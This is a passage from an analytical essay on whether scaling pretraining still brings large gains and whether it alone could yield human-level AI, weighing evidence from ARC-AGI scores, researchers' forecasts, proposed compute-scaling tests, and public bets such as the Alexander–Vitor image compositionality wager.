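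ARC-AGI-1 is better evidence against maximalism. François Chollet designed its puzzles to test whether a system could pick up a new rule from a few examples. Scores rose by only about 5 percentage points between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, despite much more pretraining. Then o3 solved about three quarters of the puzzles with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained the tested version on some of the public puzzles, which probably helped. A much larger base model might eventually have solved the puzzles without reasoning training, but the scores up to 2024 gave little sign of it.

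ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing how well models learn something new. *Unsolved research problems* notes that DeepMind's MuZero could play 57 Atari games but couldn't have played a 58th without further training. In ARC-AGI-3, the system has to work out what each game requires. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software setup and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The gap between the two scores shows how much the surrounding software matters, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the improvement came from scale.

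These results also show that a claim in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, that no language model has come close to succeeding on ARC-AGI, is out of date. They don't refute Chollet's older view that language models are a dead end on the way to AGI, because the systems that now score well combine pretraining with other methods.

Optimists' predictions have had mixed results too. Patel recalls that in 2023 Amodei expected that, within three years, it would be hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks Amodei was right, but Patel had assumed that such a system could also automate large parts of office work, and it couldn't. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and he later said this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*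 (June 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so the forecast was at least close for his own company. Amodei regards the share of code as a weak measure, because engineers do much else.

A dispute in November 2026 shows how uneven AI abilities had become. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, completed with Claude. An announcement is weaker evidence than a proof that independent mathematicians have checked. When Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun asked why cars still could not drive themselves everywhere and in all conditions, when developers have billions of hours of driving data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours.

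One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours of learning to see and move. Sutskever had partly answered this a year earlier, when he recalled that at five, after a childhood spent mostly at home, he could recognize cars well enough to drive. Transformer adds that Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. By comparison, a learner who practices for 50 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 1,500 miles.

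Driving is an important example because data is much less scarce for it than for many other skills. It is evidence that current methods in general use data inefficiently. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Waymo's system is not one, and weaker still about whether AI could match people at work done on a computer.

### If scaled models find the missing method

Scaling might also lead to human-level AI indirectly. Larger models could become good enough at AI research to invent whatever present methods lack, such as a form of continual learning. Altman seems to have had something like this in mind when he bet on a new architecture. According to Marcus's account of the talk, Altman advised using AI to help look for the breakthrough.

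Some evidence supports a milder version. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's work about 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. A 20% speedup would cut six years of research to five. METR's later study of Anthropic attributed a much larger acceleration mostly to AI. None of this shows that a model can invent an advance as important as the transformer, since most of the help could come from writing code and running experiments.

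Amodei cited Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 80% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most five times as fast. The remaining 20% might well include choosing which problem to work on and recognizing a promising idea, the kind of judgment that Altman says models lack. Models could therefore need this judgment to discover how to acquire it.

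Compute may be less of an obstacle. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, equivalent to about two from 2025. AI researchers could test many ideas at that scale. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. Someone with 50 promising ideas still has to find out which will keep working at larger scales. Many of Magic's improvements to tiny models, for example, failed on bigger ones.

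Whether this route counts as maximalism depends on what the research models can do before they find the new method. If they already match people across the full range of intellectual work, present methods have produced human-level AI and maximalism is true. If, for example, they are excellent at AI research but could not learn other jobs at any attainable scale, human-level AI still depends on a new idea. This is the gains-plus-advance view, except that a model makes the advance. Someone who holds it and expects the advance soon may predict human-level AI as early as any maximalist.

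### What the critics accept

Most of these critics agree that scaling improves models. Sutskever said that a hundred times the scale would certainly make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that AI had returned to an "age of research." This may fall slightly short of the claim that scaling has large gains ahead, depending on how large a difference he expects. Chollet accepted that language models could still become more powerful and useful. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun also considers them useful and good with symbols, but this is a view of existing models and doesn't show what he expects from larger ones.

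Marcus comes closest to rejecting both the claim that scaling has large gains ahead and the claim that scaling alone could suffice for human-level AI. In 2022 he granted that language models had at least a little more room to improve. In early 2026 he described the latest large models from Meta and xAI as colossally expensive experiments that had failed. He said Meta's model was "good but not great" and that Musk had admitted xAI was not built right the first time.

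Neither case tests the gains claim, because outsiders can't compare either model with a smaller one trained the same way. Musk's admission was about how the company was built, which could include its staff and its training methods. Marcus uses both cases mainly to argue that scaling won't reach AGI, and he doesn't predict how much a larger model would improve. So even he is better described as doubting the gains claim than as arguing that it is false.

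## What evidence would tell the positions apart

An observation helps settle a dispute only if it is more likely under one position than the other. Falling loss, for example, does little to decide between Amodei's position and Sutskever's, because both expect larger models to be better.

### What each position leads you to expect

The table compares the gains claim, the gains-plus-advance claim, maximalism and the view that returns are ending. The fourth position is that a much larger training run with the same recipe would now improve a model far less than earlier scale-ups did. The table uses the stronger form of the gains-plus-advance claim, that human-level AI requires a new method.

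A position predicts an observation if people who hold the position should expect that observation. It allows the observation if they could accept it without changing their minds, and forbids the observation if they would have to give up the position.

| Observation | Returns are ending | Gains claim | Gains plus a necessary advance | Maximalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger run with the same recipe reaches the loss forecast from smaller runs | Allows | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
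| The larger run improves success on a fixed set of tasks about as much as earlier scale-ups did | Forbids | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
| The larger run improves success on those tasks far less | Predicts | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Tasks that critics chose beforehand as needing a new idea stay unsolved while other scores rise | Allows | Allows | Predicts | Allows |
| An old recipe solves most of the critics' tasks once the model is large enough | Allows | Allows | Allows | Predicts |
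| Developers build human-level AI by enlarging an old recipe | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Predicts |
| Developers build human-level AI with a new method | Allows | Allows | Predicts | Allows |
| An old recipe falls short of human level with all the compute and data attainable this century | Predicts | Allows | Predicts | Forbids |

A company with enough chips could find out fairly soon whether a larger training run still improves success on tasks, which would test the gains claim over that range. Maximalism is much harder to refute. The only observation in the table that would rule it out requires every chip and every text that could exist this century, so earlier evidence could make maximalism less likely but not refute it.

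### Weighing one result

Suppose a company trains a much larger model and its loss falls as predicted. The probabilities below are invented. The positions must not overlap in this calculation, so "gains claim" here means that scaling still has large gains ahead and maximalism is false.

| Position | Belief before the result | Chance of the result if the position is true | Product | Belief after the result |
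|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns are ending | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Gains claim | 40% | 0.9 | 0.36 | 54% |
| Maximalism | 20% | 0.95 | 0.19 | 28% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.67. The result is three times as likely if the gains claim is true as if returns are ending, so the odds between those two move from even to three to one in favor of the gains claim. The result is only 1.06 times as likely under maximalism as under the gains claim (0.95 / 0.9). Maximalism rises from 20% to 28% almost entirely because it is now less probable that returns are ending. About 13 such results, all independent, would double the odds of maximalism against the gains claim.

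The threefold ratio depends on the 0.3. Someone who thinks returns are ending because lower loss has stopped helping users would still expect the loss to fall on schedule, with a probability of perhaps 0.8. Using 0.8 instead of 0.3 would shrink the ratio to about 1.1.

We could distinguish maximalism from the gains claim much better if an old training recipe, scaled up much further, solved most of the tasks that critics had said needed a new idea. If the probability of that result were 0.3 under maximalism and 0.05 under the gains claim alone, seeing it would multiply the odds of maximalism over the gains claim alone by six.

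### Tests worth running

The most direct test of the gains claim is to train models with the same recipe on different amounts of compute, such as 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer would publish its forecast for the largest model before training it, then give all three the same post-training and test them on the same unpublished tasks. If the second tenfold increase in compute improved scores about as much as the first, the gains claim would hold up to 10²⁷ FLOP. The two smaller runs would add only 11% to the largest model's pretraining compute.

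"The same post-training" could mean the same number of tokens or the same amount of compute. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, the largest of these models would have ten times as many parameters as the smallest, so it would need about ten times as much compute to generate each token during reinforcement learning. The two comparisons might give different results, so it would be best to report both.

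Another test needs no new training. OpenAI's chart shows the losses of 13 base models by date. The company could plot the same losses against training compute, as Raschka wants, and mark which models share a recipe. Models with the same recipe would lie along one curve, and its slope would show how much extra size lowers the loss. A model with a better recipe would lie on a lower curve.

That plot would help to explain why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and used its spare compute for a few successively larger runs. The five or six months between the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for this if the largest runs take three or four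 months, as outsiders usually estimate. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but considers it the leading explanation. A delayed scale-up and a burst of better methods look alike when plotted by date, but would look different when plotted by compute.

To test maximalism, someone would have to run an old recipe at a new scale. Companies have little reason to do this because their newer recipes are better, but a smaller version may be affordable. Magic reported spending about $0.5 million on a run with half of GPT-3's compute. At that price, running GPT-3's recipe with 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times its original compute and nearly half the estimate for GPT-4, would cost roughly $30 million. With enough text of the same kind, the result would show how much of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from size. The run would be a small version of the experiment Marcus had in mind in 2022,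 when he wrote about a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3.

Before anyone trains the model, critics should name the kinds of task that they think need a new idea and say how well a system must do on them. The testers should then draw fresh examples, keep them private, and include work that a program can't grade. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a machine has to judge success. He compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, and finds that the length of real research tasks that models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His comparison doesn't separate the effect of scale from that of method, but it shows that a verdict on whether scaling still has large gains ahead could depend on the kind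 of task.

### What only the laboratories know

Outsiders lack most of the data these tests need: the compute used for each run, the changes in recipe between runs, the losses of abandoned models, and the forecasts companies made before training. Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so Anthropic probably has a record of forecasts and results. A company could publish such a record without the details of its recipes. The record would be most informative if it included every large run, because companies tend to release the models that turned out well.

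Unreleased models can also change how a trend looks. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's evidence included scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. thezvi says the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Including them raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

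### Evidence that separates the positions poorly

A single disappointing model is weak evidence because many things could have caused the poor result. In late 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion had improved on earlier models far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule and that all the leading laboratories were disappointed with their large runs. Understanding AI compared these reports with SemiAnalysis's claim that Opus had scaled as it should. Nobody had published the losses, so readers could not tell which account was right.

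An impressive model can also be misleading evidence. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using the tests people cared about in each period. But GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so its scores are a poor argument for larger pretraining runs.

Benchmark records usually come from systems that changed in many ways at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. It attributes these scores to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Someone who expects large gains from scale and someone who thinks pretraining has few gains left could both have predicted such records, since reinforcement learning might have produced most of the improvement.

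Company spending on data centers is weak evidence that scaling pretraining still works. People argue that executives wouldn't otherwise spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but a company that expected nothing more from pretraining might build the same data centers for other uses. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and experiments and reinforcement learning take a large share of the rest. It would be better evidence if a company compared its own models at several sizes and then committed most of a new site to one pretraining run, though even that would only show what its executives believed.

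### The argument that every exponential flattens

Skeptics often answer a chart of rising AI ability by saying that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off. Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that no process grows forever but points out that this doesn't tell you when the growth will stop.

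He gives examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would change. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that solar power's growth would slow. Early in 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's chart of task lengths and forecast a slowdown, but the next model released exceeded their forecast.

Alexander says the best approach is to model the process, including the growth of data centers and the speed of algorithmic progress. He says anyone who can't do that should fall back on Lindy's law. If the scaling era began in 2019, it had lasted seven years when he wrote, so Lindy's law gives it an even chance of lasting seven more and a 22% chance of ending within two.

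That estimate depends on the date you count from. Alexander says to count from the trend's last change, and Epoch AI's index changed slope in April 2024, about two years before his essay. Counting from then gives roughly a 50% chance of another change within two years, although that change could be upward. His list of premature predictions also leaves out any that proved right, so it can't show how often such predictions fail.

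The essay succeeds as a reply to the slogan "every exponential flattens", which has a likelihood ratio of about 1 because all four positions are compatible with growth that eventually stops. But the essay defends the overall trend in AI ability, which includes gains from new methods. In Alexander's own example, the aircraft speed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved, reached its limit and gave way to another, until ramjets topped out at about 3,500 kilometers an hour. The record kept rising after propellers had stopped improving. Similarly, AI ability could keep rising after larger pretraining runs had stopped bringing large gains.

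### The bet on image generation

The best-documented public bet in this debate was about compositionality, which in image generation means putting the parts of a scene together as the prompt describes. DALL-E 2 tended to draw the right objects but mix up their relations. After Alexander made a prediction about DALL-E's mistakes in 2022, a commenter called Vitor, who thought these failures showed the model had no real understanding of the world, bet him $100.

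They agreed on five prompts, such as "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick." The best image model available on June 1, 2025, would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results over time.

| Date | Model | Prompts right, out of five | Who graded |
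|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement as judge |

In 2022, Alexander counted three successes for Imagen and declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He withdrew the claim after graders at Surge AI, a data-labeling company, found only one success. Other forecasters also expected a win too early. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the 85 participants in *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win at 90%, but the answer was no.

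The outcome counts against the claim that these prompts would need an entirely new paradigm, but it is weaker evidence about scale. Surge AI had described the bet as a test of whether "bigger (but not fundamentally different) models" would fix the errors, but the terms allowed any kind of model. A reader pointed out on Marcus's blog that DALL-E learned to match captions with pictures, which a model can usually do well while ignoring word order. Imagen used a large language model trained on ordinary text. So even the first improvement in the series involved a change in method as well as any change in size.

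In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar examples. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported a failure on a crowded scene that included a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper. Alexander thought planning and checking might fix the problem, but left open whether those skills would emerge from scaling or developers would have to add them.

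Marcus's favorite test has had a similar history. In *Image generation*, he reported in June 2025 that Google's Imagen 4 had failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. By April 2026, Willison (2026) had published a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. One picture doesn't establish a success rate, and the prompt had been famous for years. The picture does show that the failure was not permanent, but it doesn't show whether a larger model or a new method fixed it.

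### Marcus's bets and other forecasts

Marcus offered Alexander a new bet in 2025. He predicted that people would still easily find failures of compositionality at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in language models. This bet is a better test of general ability, because nobody can train on examples that critics haven't yet invented. But it would be hard to judge without an agreed meaning of "easily", and if Marcus lost, the system that proved him wrong might well contain a method he had recommended.

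Marcus had earlier offered a bet to Elon Musk, who had said that AGI might arrive before 2029. *Gary Marcus*, an archive of passages from Alexander's blog, describes the terms. Marcus listed five achievements and would concede if AI managed at least three before 2029. One was to read a new novel that nobody had yet discussed and answer complicated questions about it. When Alexander wrote about the bet, the stake had reached $500,000 but Musk had not responded. Metaculus lists a 97% chance that more than two of the five will happen before 2030.

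Marcus did make a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-caliber book and an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. Alexander thought the terms favored Marcus too much, because Marcus might claim victory if AI made the discovery in 2026 but fell just short on the book, even though most people would consider that very fast progress. A win for Marcus would therefore be little evidence about whether scaling still brings large gains. A loss wouldn't support maximalism either, because neither this bet nor the offer to Musk restricts the methods developers can use.

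Outsiders can now partly check a forecast Pachocki made when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. He told reporters to expect "pretty significant improvements in the short term" and extremely significant ones in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. By November, the company's published loss had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.76. The forecast was right about pretraining, but Pachocki presumably knew what OpenAI was already training, and he didn't say how much of the improvement would come from size.

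A bet on the gains claim would need different terms. The two sides would agree on a set of unpublished tasks and the smallest improvement that counts as large. A developer would then report how two models scored on those tasks, both built with the same recipe and post-training but one pretrained with ten times the compute of the other. Marcus and Alexander could agree on these terms, but only a company that had trained both models could settle the bet.
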